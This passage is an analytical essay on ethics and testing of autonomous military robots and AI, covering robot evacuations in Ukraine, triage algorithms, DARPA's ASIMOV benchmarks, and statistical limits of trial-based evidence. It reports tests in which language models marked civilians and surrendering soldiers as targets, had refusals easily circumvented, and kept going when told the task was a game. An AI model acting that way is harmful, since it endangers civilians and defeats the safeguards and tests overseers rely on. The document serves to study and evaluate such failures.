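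The sergeant could also send the robot in with its gun locked. It can switch on a light, tell everyone to lie down, and show the soldiers who is where before they follow. If this leads to 0.06 expected deaths among soldiers and 0.04 among civilians, it is better for both groups than sending soldiers in first. Compared with letting the robot fire freely, it leads to 0.04 more expected deaths among soldiers and 0.11 fewer among civilians, so only someone who valued a civilian's life at about a third of a soldier's or less would prefer to unlock the gun.

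These figures would differ in another room, and the locked gun could be the worst choice if the gunman had already begun shooting hostages. Still, the example suggests that much of the benefit to soldiers comes from having a machine in the doorway, whether or not it decides when to shoot. The remaining 0.04 is the "some risk" that Walzer asks soldiers to accept, and it is much smaller than the risk without the robot.

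### Shooting down what is already in the air

Armies already let computers decide, without human approval, when to destroy a rocket or missile that is about to hit a vehicle. Israeli tanks have used one such active protection system, called Trophy, in combat since 2011. Its radars detect an approaching projectile, and a computer tracks it and works out whether it will hit. If it will, a launcher turns and fires a burst of metal that breaks up the warhead or sets it off early. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in roughly half a second, so the crew's only real decision is whether to have the system switched on.

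Such a system is already an autonomous weapon, but it aims at small objects flying very fast towards a vehicle, and hardly any civilian object looks like that on radar. The harder problem is protecting people nearby, because the burst of metal and fragments of the warhead it destroys can both hit soldiers walking beside the vehicle. Drozd, a Soviet system of the 1980s, was notorious for this. Later designs fire in a narrower cone, but commanders still have to switch the system off or keep infantry at a distance, even though infantry usually walk close to a vehicle for protection.

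On a tank, the system at least protects a crew. If an army fitted one to the patrol's robot, an interception might endanger two soldiers to save a machine. The system would need to locate the soldiers and determine whom the grenade threatens. If they are crouching behind the robot and the grenade is about to explode against it, intercepting may well be safer for them. If they are ten metres to one side, in the path of the burst, the system should probably let the grenade hit the robot.

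Drones are harder to stop. Andriy Kushnerov, who commands a Ukrainian ground-robot platoon, said in LB.ua's *Evacuating wounded from kill zone* (2026) that automated turrets have trouble detecting, tracking and hitting first-person-view drones. A turret may not detect a drone against a line of trees until it is 50 to 100 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in about two to four seconds. A person could just about react in that time, but probably could not also check who was standing behind the drone.

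### Rescue by robot in Ukraine

Ukraine's official mission counts combine rescue with supply, and Farrell notes that the vast majority are simple supply runs. *Robots at work* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives a combined headline figure of about 112,000 missions from January to early September. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps carried out more than 18,000 robot missions in its first year and evacuated more than 600 wounded, or about one for every 30 missions. According to Bidochko, the 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its evacuations of the wounded and dead from the battlefield.

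Rescues attempted without robots show most clearly why they are useful. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes how a drone hit an armoured vehicle sent to reach one casualty, killing the driver. Six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same man. Robots also let a unit keep trying after losses that would stop most commanders from sending another crew. One severely wounded soldier spent 33 days in a settlement under Russian control, and the President of Ukraine (2025) decorated the medical battalion that got him out after six failed attempts. Bidochko reports that the battalion lost six robots in those attempts, and that the seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive.

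Evacuation by ground robot spares rescuers the journey, but the wounded person still has to make it, usually without a medic. Ihor Lutsenko, a serviceman who founded a centre supporting aerial reconnaissance, told LB.ua's readers that ground robots are generally unsuitable for the wounded and that units use them out of desperation. He said the robots usually travel at 7 to 10 kilometres an hour at best. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a 14-kilometre evacuation, which would take about an hour and a half to two hours at that speed if nothing went wrong. The soldier first needed more than a litre of blood, which a drone delivered to his position.

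Robot evacuations often go wrong. Maksym Shtrul, who commands a medical company, said that an early operation took about four robots to evacuate one soldier, and that about 15 drones and artillery attacked a single robot during a mission, according to Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*. In August 2026, a robot evacuation failed to keep rescuers out of danger. Two wounded men were lying strapped to a robot in the middle of a road while a Russian drone hunted it. An officer, Vladyslav Polskyi, who received Ukraine's highest honour, drove out to them in a pickup truck without body armour or jamming equipment and brought them back.

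Designers also make choices for the passenger. Kushnerov compares Maul, an enclosed robot that can reach 60 kilometres an hour, with Termit, an open one that reaches about 15. Maul's capsule stops fragments, but it is hard to climb out of, and its passenger depends entirely on the operator if the link fails. Termit's passenger lies in a cradle under a ballistic blanket and can get out. *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues*, an AFP report in The Standard, describes a robot that hit a mine while carrying a wounded man. Its pilot saw him crawl away through the smoke, and the team sent another robot for him.

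Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025) explains that losing the control link to an evacuation robot is dangerous for any passenger, because a stranded casualty is exposed to drones. This is a strong reason to give the robot software that can drive it to cover or bring it home by itself. The robot has no gun, so even its worst mistakes, though serious, would not be deliberate attacks on anyone.

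It is hard to say how often these missions succeed. In the same article, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade counted two robots lost in 60 missions, a far lower loss rate than Shtrul's four robots for one man. But the terrain, period and mix of tasks differ, and units choose which figures to give reporters.

A Finnish simulation offers a more systematic estimate. In *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles*, Halme, Andersson and colleagues (2026) had 470 participants, mostly conscripts, fight 44 virtual skirmishes in which a platoon with three evacuation robots defended itself against a mechanised company. The enemy or equipment failure put 70 of the 132 robots (53 per cent) out of action. The paper reports that 22 of 27 evacuations (81 per cent) succeeded, but it leaves out seven that were still under way when time ran out. Counting those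 as unsuccessful lowers the rate to 65 per cent.

An officer secretly drove the robots even when participants believed that they were autonomous, so the result does not measure how well software would do. The simulation also did not model injuries well enough to estimate how many casualties would have lived. Its most useful lesson is that if half the robots near the front line are going to be lost, armies need many cheap ones, as Halme and colleagues recommend.

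More equipment would also help the wounded in Ukraine, and would probably save more people than any triage program. Bohdan Korylchuk, who heads the medical service of the Khartiia corps, reported an 80 per cent shortage of the armoured medical vehicles needed for the second stage of evacuation. He estimated that enough robots and armour would raise survival at the front by 30 per cent and cut evacuation times from eight hours to three.

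### The robot carrying medicine

Rescuing the wounded can conflict with a robot's orders. In 2014, the US Office of Naval Research was funding a project on moral competence in robots at Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer. Rensselaer describes one of the project's examples, in which a robot taking urgently needed medication to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone and must decide whether to stop and help.

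The order to deliver medicine is meant to save lives, so obedience and compassion both give the robot reasons to stop and reasons to go on. Suppose that stopping for 20 minutes lowers the Marine's risk of death from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, which saves 0.4 lives on average. If three patients are waiting for the medicine and the delay raises each one's risk of death by 5 percentage points, it causes 0.15 deaths on average, so the robot should stop. If ten patients are waiting and the delay raises each one's risk by 10 points, it causes one death on average, so the robot should go on.

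The robot probably doesn't know how many patients are waiting or how sick they are. It should ask, and its orders should already include a rule for when it has no link, such as "stop for up to ten minutes for anyone who will die without help". It should also look for a way to help both the Marine and the patients. The robot is already going to a hospital, where the Marine needs to be, so it can take him along if there is room on board. GCN's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* describes a harsher version, in which the robot would have to drop the medicine to carry the soldier.

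If the robot stops, it must then decide whether to pull the Marine's leg straight. This will hurt terribly, but he may bleed to death internally otherwise. Most people would find the decision easy, particularly if he is conscious and agrees, but a program might not. The deletion test from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's work on double effect would classify the pain as a means of saving him, for the same reason that it misclassified the broken arm in the burning house. A robot that applied the test strictly would not straighten his leg, even to save his life.

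Selmer Bringsjord planned to run a very fast ethical check on every decision and start slower, deeper reasoning only when that check found a difficulty. He argued that no finite list of rules written beforehand could cover everything that happens in war. Matthias Scheutz, who led the project, told GCN that the people who deploy a robot must choose its ethical rules, within the law. He also wanted the robot to justify its choices in terms people could understand, and thought that reporting that an action had the highest utility was not enough.

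### Triage when the experts disagree

Engineers can test a self-driving car against traffic rules, but triage has no agreed set of right answers to test against, because experienced medics who see the same casualties sometimes choose differently. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called In the Moment that tries to build trustworthy software for such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) set out a plan for two years of work on triage in small units, followed by 18 months on mass casualties.

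The method comes from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about the edge of a tumour. Researchers there ask many experts to draw the edge and check whether a program's line falls within their range. In the Moment uses a similar method for decisions. Researchers give trusted medics difficult scenarios and use the answers to measure attributes that shape the medics' choices. They then run an algorithm on the same scenarios and score how closely it matches a given person.

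The programme's final test compares an algorithm aligned with those attributes, a baseline algorithm not aligned with them, and a human medic. Other triage professionals read the decisions without knowing who or what made them, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

Published work on the triage problem has mostly examined whether language models can be steered. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced 62 scenarios labelled with six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that some people deserve help more than others. The model is given a target, such as high risk aversion, and scores a point if it picks the answer labelled that way. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tests high and low versions of each attribute and reports accuracy gains of up to 30 per cent over strong prompting methods. "Accuracy" here means giving the answer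 that fits the requested attribute, so a model could score perfectly even if following that attribute would cause patients to die.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which the most seriously injured person is a thief. The baseline model treats the thief first because of the injuries, while a model told to give great weight to moral desert (what each person deserves) would have a reason to treat someone else first. On a battlefield, that setting could put an enemy prisoner last, which the Geneva Conventions forbid. An army has to remove the unlawful settings before it offers its medics adjustable values.

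The In the Moment programme accepts that experts disagree and asks only for decisions that a trusted expert might have made. This is reasonable for choices between two defensible options, but matching one expert when others disagree does not show that a decision is right. A whole group of experts can share a mistake, and an algorithm that repeats it will score well. Somebody also has to choose which expert to match. If one medic tends to stay with the patient already under treatment and another switches to whoever is worst hurt, a wounded private's chances could depend on whose profile the robot loaded. Human medics differ in the same way, but an army can load one profile onto a thousand robots, so one medic's tendencies could affect far more patients.

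Software must also work out how badly hurt people are. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) combined several computer-vision models with rules written by experts. This raised triage accuracy in field trials from 14 to 53 per cent, but the system still got nearly half of the casualties wrong. Its developers want it to support human responders, not replace them. *ATRACT* (2026), which combines drone cameras with sensors that soldiers wear, also leaves the final decision to a person.

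Wearable sensors could unintentionally bias the system toward soldiers. The patrol's soldiers would wear them and the villagers would not, so the system would have a pulse reading for every soldier but only an image of each villager. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns of rescue systems in which visibility to the system comes to determine who is eligible for rescue. A casualty robot should treat a missing pulse reading as a reason to go and check on the person.

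### How people judge robots that kill to save lives

Scheutz, the psychologist Bertram Malle and their colleagues have studied what people expect of robots in such dilemmas. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), they told 316 people about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless a repairman, or in some versions a repair robot, diverted it towards one. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to divert the train, and blamed it more for not doing so.

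*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) examined a military case in which a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone had to choose between striking a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. More than 80 per cent of the participants who were willing to judge the machines said that the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three was deciding. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this difference largely disappeared for the machines. This is probably because people saw the pilot, but not the machines, as under orders from commanders who had approved the strike.

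Only 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, and 51 per cent about the drone. Scheutz and Malle reviewed this research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021) and concluded that people can imagine what a difficult decision is like for a human and make allowances for it, but do not do the same for a machine. They recommend that robots state their justifications. These surveys are about imaginary cases, and an army should not take them as permission to build robots that sacrifice one person for several. But they do suggest that people will blame a robot for failing to protect someone, even if all its rules were prohibitions.

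### When soldiers protect the robot

A robot loses much of its benefit if soldiers risk their lives for it. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, who described naming their robots and feeling angry or sad when one was destroyed. They said these feelings did not affect their decisions, but people do not always know what affects their decisions. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) describes a soldier in Iraq who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot.

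In two recent Ukrainian cases that look similar, the soldiers were taking risks for the wounded, as soldiers did before there were robots. In December 2025, a robot on its way to a wounded soldier fell into a snow-covered crater, and a mortar crew came out and pushed it free, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground drone evacuates 9 wounded soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast*. In September 2026, a robot carried away civilians whom a Russian drone had wounded in their house, and soldiers walked beside it the whole way to shield the civilians (Mukhina, 2026, in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*).

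A patrol's sergeant can order soldiers not to leave cover to retrieve an empty casualty robot. The soldiers then need to know whether it is empty, so the robot should report by radio when it is carrying someone. It should also not have a name, a face or a voice that cries for help.

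## Testing whether a robot is ethically fit for use

Before an army sends either of the patrol's robots into a village, someone has to decide whether it is fit to go. Part of that decision is ordinary engineering. Testers can count how often the casualty robot finishes a ten-kilometre drive or how often the machine gun jams, because everyone agrees on what counts as finishing or jamming.

To count a robot's ethical failures, testers need scenarios that people accept as a fair sample of what the robot will meet, and a standard of correct conduct for each one. They also need to grade the scenarios by difficulty. Otherwise, a robot that behaves well in 99 empty fields but shoots a farmer in the only village would score 99 per cent. The standard is easy to set for a prisoner with raised hands. It is harder to set for a gunner with a woman in the next room, because two careful officers could disagree,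 as medics do about triage. A tester who marks one answer as correct in such a case is measuring whether the robot's choice matches one officer's judgement.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited companies and universities to build tests of whether autonomous weapons are ethically fit for use. The programme pays for the tests and does not develop weapons. DARPA encouraged teams to devise "autonomy readiness levels" modelled on the technology readiness levels of the 1970s, which express in one number how close a technology is to use. The new levels would follow the Defense Department's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

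Those words are too vague to score, so each team breaks them down into things a computer can record in a simulation, such as whether the weapon identified its target, how close a civilian was, and whether another target was available. Teams also include adherence to the commander's intent, which DARPA treats as central, so obedience becomes part of the ethical score. If a team adds everything together, following orders closely could offset endangering civilians, so obedience and civilian safety need separate scores.

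Testers also need to see how the software reached a decision. One robot may hold fire because it recognised a child and another because its camera failed, but the outcome looks the same. DARPA therefore wants "test ports", which let testers read information from inside the software.

The programme has two 12-month phases. The scenarios become harder over time, with weaker communications, changed rules of engagement and an enemy who uses deception or perfidy. DARPA also set targets for the tests themselves. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score, should reach 80 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. Repeatability should rise from 68 to 95 per cent. In DARPA's example, if 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, repeatability is 60 per cent. This measures only consistency, so a benchmark could meet the target and still give wrong scores.

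DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research centre, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). According to Copernical's *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems* (2025), CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts and uses these networks to rate how ethically challenging the scenarios are. The UNSW team, led by Deane-Peter Baker, works with Arizona State University. Baker told ASU News that international debate had stayed general, while this project would evaluate particular systems.

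The New Republic reported that DARPA's budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible."

### How one benchmark scores a drone

The fullest account of a working test is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026), from a DARPA-funded group that includes Kitware. It describes a system in which a user writes a scenario in ordinary language and a language model converts it into simulator settings. Software then generates thousands of variants with different weather, positions and numbers of bystanders. In its trial, the group broke the five principles down into 43 attributes, 121 kinds of behaviour and finally 135 checks, such as whether the software detected a vehicle in at least half of the frames that showed it.

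Each run of a check has a difficulty of up to 100. A table rates every condition that could make the check harder, and the lowest rating becomes the run's difficulty. In the table for detecting vehicles, no rain rates 10 and the thickest fog rates 100, so a dry run in the thickest fog has a difficulty of only 10. This rule prevents a drone from earning a high level in conditions that were easy in any respect, but two drones with the same level may have faced very different conditions.

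The way the scores combine is more worrying, because failing an easy check can raise the score. Each group of checks is scored at the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed, and failed checks are left out. In one worked example, a system passes checks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with a "confidence" (the share of checks passed) of 100 per cent. On the next run it fails the easiest check. Its confidence falls to about 67 per cent but its score rises to 50, so anyone who looked only at the score would prefer the second run.

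Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for military targets such as a mobile radar. Across 215 configurations, the drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in easy runs, so they concluded that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be. A test of mission success alone would have missed this problem. However, a careful reader of the design could have predicted it, because the conditions they list for acting on a target concern how certain the identification is, and none mentions bystanders. It is therefore still unclear whether the benchmark can reveal a fault that nobody expected.

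They also acknowledge that writing the checks takes a lot of expert labour, and that a simulation cannot test whether a physical kill switch works.

Somebody must also decide how much each score counts. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, compared ways of doing this automatically. They used artificial data about one autonomous weapon in two kinds of scenario, with a score for protecting its own force and another for proportionality:

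| Scenario | Force protection | Proportionality | Total with weights 0.54 and 0.46 | Total with weights 0.07 and 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 4 | 9.94 | 4.77 |
| Second | 8 | 10 | 8.92 | 9.86 |

A higher total means the scenario suits the weapon better. The first pair of weights depends only on how the scores varied in simulation, while the second also uses an expert's expectations. Changing the weights reverses the ranking, which Akay and colleagues see as a reason to include human judgement before the simulations start.

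However, their reasoning about variation is flawed. They argue that casualties should carry less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then vary little. That is sensible for choosing among equally deadly options, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to use the weapon at all.

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, partly funded by DARPA, describe a method for determining a weapon's legal and ethical readiness. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* still lists ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems under one of the agency's budget lines.

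### Doubts about scoring ethics

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn’t quantitative". He argued that people develop moral character by making some poor decisions and learning from them, so a program cannot acquire it the way it can learn chess, through billions of repetitions. This is a good reason not to call a robot ethical. But an army mainly needs to know whether the robot will do what the law and its orders require, and a test can provide some evidence of that even if the robot has no moral character.

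A philosopher whose team DARPA had rejected found it absurd that Raytheon, now RTX, should help work out the ethics of weapons it would make. Asaro replied that contractors decide such things anyway. As a partial safeguard, a government team evaluates the benchmarks, and DARPA intends to make the tools public. But contractors still draft the list of what counts as good conduct, and running the test won't easily reveal what they left out.

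Jeremy Davis, another philosopher who had applied, feared that soldiers would excuse a killing by saying the computer had told them to do it. A readiness level could add to this danger if a sergeant took "level 7" as permission to stop watching the robot.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof, a visiting scholar at DARPA, offered a modest defence, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. The teams could show this only if they published their failures as fully as their successes.

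In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) objects to this whole line of inquiry. She wants people to ask whether current practice is leading to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons legally compliant. Benchmarks that score a weapon mission by mission cannot answer her question.

### Checking a mission before launch

A test samples what a robot does. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and their partners instead check the plan that it will follow. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, write a mission as a series of goals. Each goal can lead to a different next step if it succeeds, if it fails for good, or if the robot recognises that continuing would violate a constraint. For the patrol's armed robot, part of a mission might look like this:

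| Goal | On success | On final failure | If a constraint is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the crossroads | Identify approaching vehicles | Return to the well | Stop and report |
| Identify approaching vehicles | Ask permission to fire | Keep the gun locked and report | Warn people and hold fire |
| Ask permission to fire | Fire | Return with the gun locked | Hold fire |

Before launch, software translates the mission into logic and tries to prove that the vehicle can carry out every goal, that no path through the plan breaks a constraint, and that at least one path could achieve the mission. Any loop needs a time limit, so the robot could not guard the crossroads indefinitely. An officer can also read the table and notice, for example, that nobody has specified what happens if the request for permission gets no answer.

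The approach developed over many years, including sea trials with underwater vehicles, and it suits armies because it resembles how they already plan. Its main weakness is that the proof assumes the robot can recognise an imminent breach, for example by telling a refugee's tractor from a military truck. A designer simply records this ability as a property of the vehicle.

The logic can also lead the software to treat a rule meant to restrict the mission as evidence that something unmentioned exists. Suppose an officer must approve every attack, but the mission names no officer. The software could conclude that an unnamed officer exists, instead of giving the reviewers the error message they needed. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language that avoids such inferences.

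### Testing the commander

A robot that passes its tests can still do harm if a commander gives it the wrong task. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a West Point project that addresses this risk. Cadets and the company Perceptronics Solutions built training software called TEELAWS, which the academy is testing in an ethics course.

A cadet first studies what a fictional autonomous weapon can and cannot do, then plays a tactical game. The cadet assigns each of the many smaller tasks in an operation, such as an ambush, to the weapon, to soldiers or to the commander. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as information arrives, then estimates the probability that the chosen action complies with the law of war. This probability is the cadet's "ethical score". The software also identifies the facts that affected the score most,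 so an instructor can discuss them.

The score measures the person's decision but doesn't test the machine. A cadet can delegate perfectly based on the weapon's description, but a real weapon may not match its description. The sergeant who relied on the misleading test report in the farmer's case might have scored well.

Boston Graf, the cadet who leads the project, says that the ethical decision is usually also the best tactical one. If so, the revealing games are those in which sparing civilians puts the cadet at a tactical disadvantage. Bartelt does not compare cadets who used the software with those who did not, so its effect on their judgement is unknown.

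### Language models with military decisions to make

Language models are easier to test than robots because researchers can put thousands of written questions to them in a laboratory. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional nations, and each nation chose three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on five military, five civilian and five dual-use targets. A dual-use target, such as a railway station, serves both soldiers and civilians. Each model ran 30 simulations, for 90 in total.

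| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Six nations each took three actions a turn for 14 turns, a total of 252 choices, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of them. But the civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp, and a single such strike would be a catastrophe.

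Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The strikes that models chose averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one question would have missed this increase.

The design probably encouraged violence, since half the options on the menu were strikes. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison, and the models are well out of date. The more recent *WARBENCH* includes legal dilemmas about human shields, heritage sites and military targets beside protected buildings.

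Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a still newer test, which uses images, and reports results from November 2026 for current models such as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers built a virtual battlefield modelled on eastern Ukraine and asked models to mark targets in drone images. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In another task, models reported whether people were visible. Each positive report led to a strike, and the model then saw the result. Most models continued after seeing casualties. Many models also marked a school in satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a US strike in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

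The models rarely refused, and their refusals were easy to get around. Vals AI did not measure the models' accuracy or compliance with the law of war, so its results show that safeguards are missing but not how often a weapon would make errors.

Google DeepMind's robot-safety tests, also named ASIMOV but separate from DARPA's programme, come closer to testing physical conduct. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes one part, a set of written dilemmas, some based on science fiction. A later version combines images with the physical limits of a particular robot. *ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model DeepMind tested, including GPT-5, violated at least 30 per cent of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

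Bad answers to written scenarios are more informative than good ones, because the scenarios supply facts that a robot would have to discover. A model that chooses to attack a building after reading that it is a hospital should not control a gun. Declining to attack is weaker evidence, since the same model may still fire at a hospital it fails to recognise. Researchers could measure how well written answers predict conduct by comparing a model's choices in the same scenarios in writing, in images, in a simulator and on a vehicle with a harmless gun.

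A model's score in a simulator may not predict how it will behave on a real street, because its conduct may depend on whether the situation seems real. In the Vals AI tests, models that had refused usually continued when they believed the task was a game.

### Three hundred trials without a violation

Suppose that everyone accepts the scenarios and the standard, and that the armed robot completes 300 trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

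*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1 per cent. A higher rate would have produced at least one violation in more than 95 of 100 such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer:

| Trials without a violation | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 per cent |
| 300 | About 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 per cent |
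| 30,000 | About 0.01 per cent |

A 1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each villager is far too high. If the robot met 40 villagers, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. The army needs about 3,000 trials without a violation to support a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000.

Those trials must also be independent, and simulated trials often are not. A generator can turn one scenario into hundreds of variants by changing the fog and the position of the sun. Suppose the 300 trials are ten scenarios with 30 variants each, and the robot behaves the same way in every variant of a scenario. The test then contains only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent.

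Independent trials can still miss rare cases. For example, a robot might behave perfectly except that it always fires at people who surrender in an unusual way, perhaps with a cardboard sign. If 1 encounter in 500 involves such a person, the chance that 300 random encounters include none is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the robot will probably finish with a perfect record. The 1 per cent bound would still be correct, because the overall error rate is only 0.2 per cent, but the robot would shoot everyone who surrendered in that way.

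Testers can run 300 trials of each rare case they know about, but not of cases they have not imagined. DARPA expected to identify more than 100 conditions for its benchmarks. Testing each one 300 times would take more than 30,000 trials, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a training ground.

An enemy can also make the cases that a robot gets wrong more common than they were in testing. Suppose the robot mistakes people carrying long pipes for fighters, and only 1 in 1,000 people it meets in testing carries one. An enemy who discovers this could pay villagers to carry pipes past the robot every day and film what happens. Testers who try to trick the robot will find some of these weaknesses first, but they can't use the number of tricks that failed to put an upper limit on how often a more inventive enemy will succeed. Publishing a benchmark, as DARPA plans to do, helps outsiders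 find its mistakes, but it also lets enemies study it and manufacturers tune their software to it. Adding secret scenarios would reduce both risks.

An army could gather more realistic evidence by running the targeting software on real patrols while the operator alone controls the gun. The software would record whom it would have attacked, and reviewers would later compare those records with what they had learned about each person. If each patrol encountered 40 villagers, 75 patrols would provide 3,000 encounters, although many would be too similar to count as independent. The count would also have to start again after every significant software update.

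## Arguments for and against delegating the decision to kill

Better tests could show how often an armed robot attacks the wrong person, but people would still disagree about whether it should choose whom to attack. Supporters of delegation argue that soldiers behave badly enough that machines could do better. Critics reply that a machine cannot exercise judgment or kill for the right reasons, that being killed by a machine violates the victim's dignity, or that robots will make governments quicker to go to war.

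### The case for a more humane robot

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects that robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers under stress commit crimes against civilians, even after training.
3. Many of these crimes come from fear, anger, frustration or a wish for revenge, and designers can build robots without those emotions.
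4. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure about a target.
5. Robots will eventually have better sensors than soldiers and combine information from more sources.
6. Robots could therefore commit fewer crimes than soldiers, and fewer civilians would die.

Arkin adds that stress distorts how people interpret information. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. One explanation is that the crew fitted new information to what they already believed and ignored whatever contradicted it. Software need not do this, although a tracking program that mislabels a man as a fighter in one frame can carry the mistake into the next.

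The main evidence for the second premise is the 2006 US Army survey in Iraq that Lin and colleagues also cited. It put anonymous questions to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
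| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

Of those surveyed, 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants, and those who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to admit it. Shay (2010) reports in *Pandora’s Box* that a repeat of the survey in 2007, with 2,279 soldiers in Iraq and 699 in Afghanistan, produced nearly the same results on ethics.

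The link with anger supports the third premise. But "mistreating" meant damaging Iraqi property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. A robot with a machine gun would not prevent much of that, because the patrol's eight soldiers would still search the houses. Most of the other questions measured attitudes, so the survey shows that many soldiers held alarming views about civilians, but not how often soldiers killed civilians unlawfully.

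Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans that comes closer to answering that question. It grouped men who had seen atrocities with those who had murdered non-combatants or helped to. The combined group made up 8 per cent of the men who had been in light combat, a third of those in moderate combat and all of those in heavy combat. Many men can witness a single atrocity, so these figures do not show how many committed one.

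Emotions can also save lives. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that, of 400 American soldiers interviewed about fighting in the Second World War, only 15 per cent had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have questioned his figures, but if they are even roughly right, reluctance to kill spared many people whom a robot would have shot.

Not all crimes in war start with a soldier's emotions. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge and recklessness, but also genocide, profit, punishment and the belief that it will help to win. He considers such thinking alien to artificial intelligence, but a government can have these aims and choose a robot's targets accordingly. Some soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, whereas a robot has no basis for refusing once its owner has removed its restrictions.

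### Abilities that the comparison assumes

The argument that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers relies on comparing today's soldiers with possible future robots. Arkin acknowledged this. His list of "daunting problems remaining" included turning the law into a form that a machine can use and telling combatants from non-combatants, and he wrote that it was too early to know whether the project would succeed. Software has improved greatly since then, but there are still no error rates to show whether a robot can recognise a civilian or a surrender as well as a careful soldier can. Expected improvements cannot justify deploying the robots an army has now.

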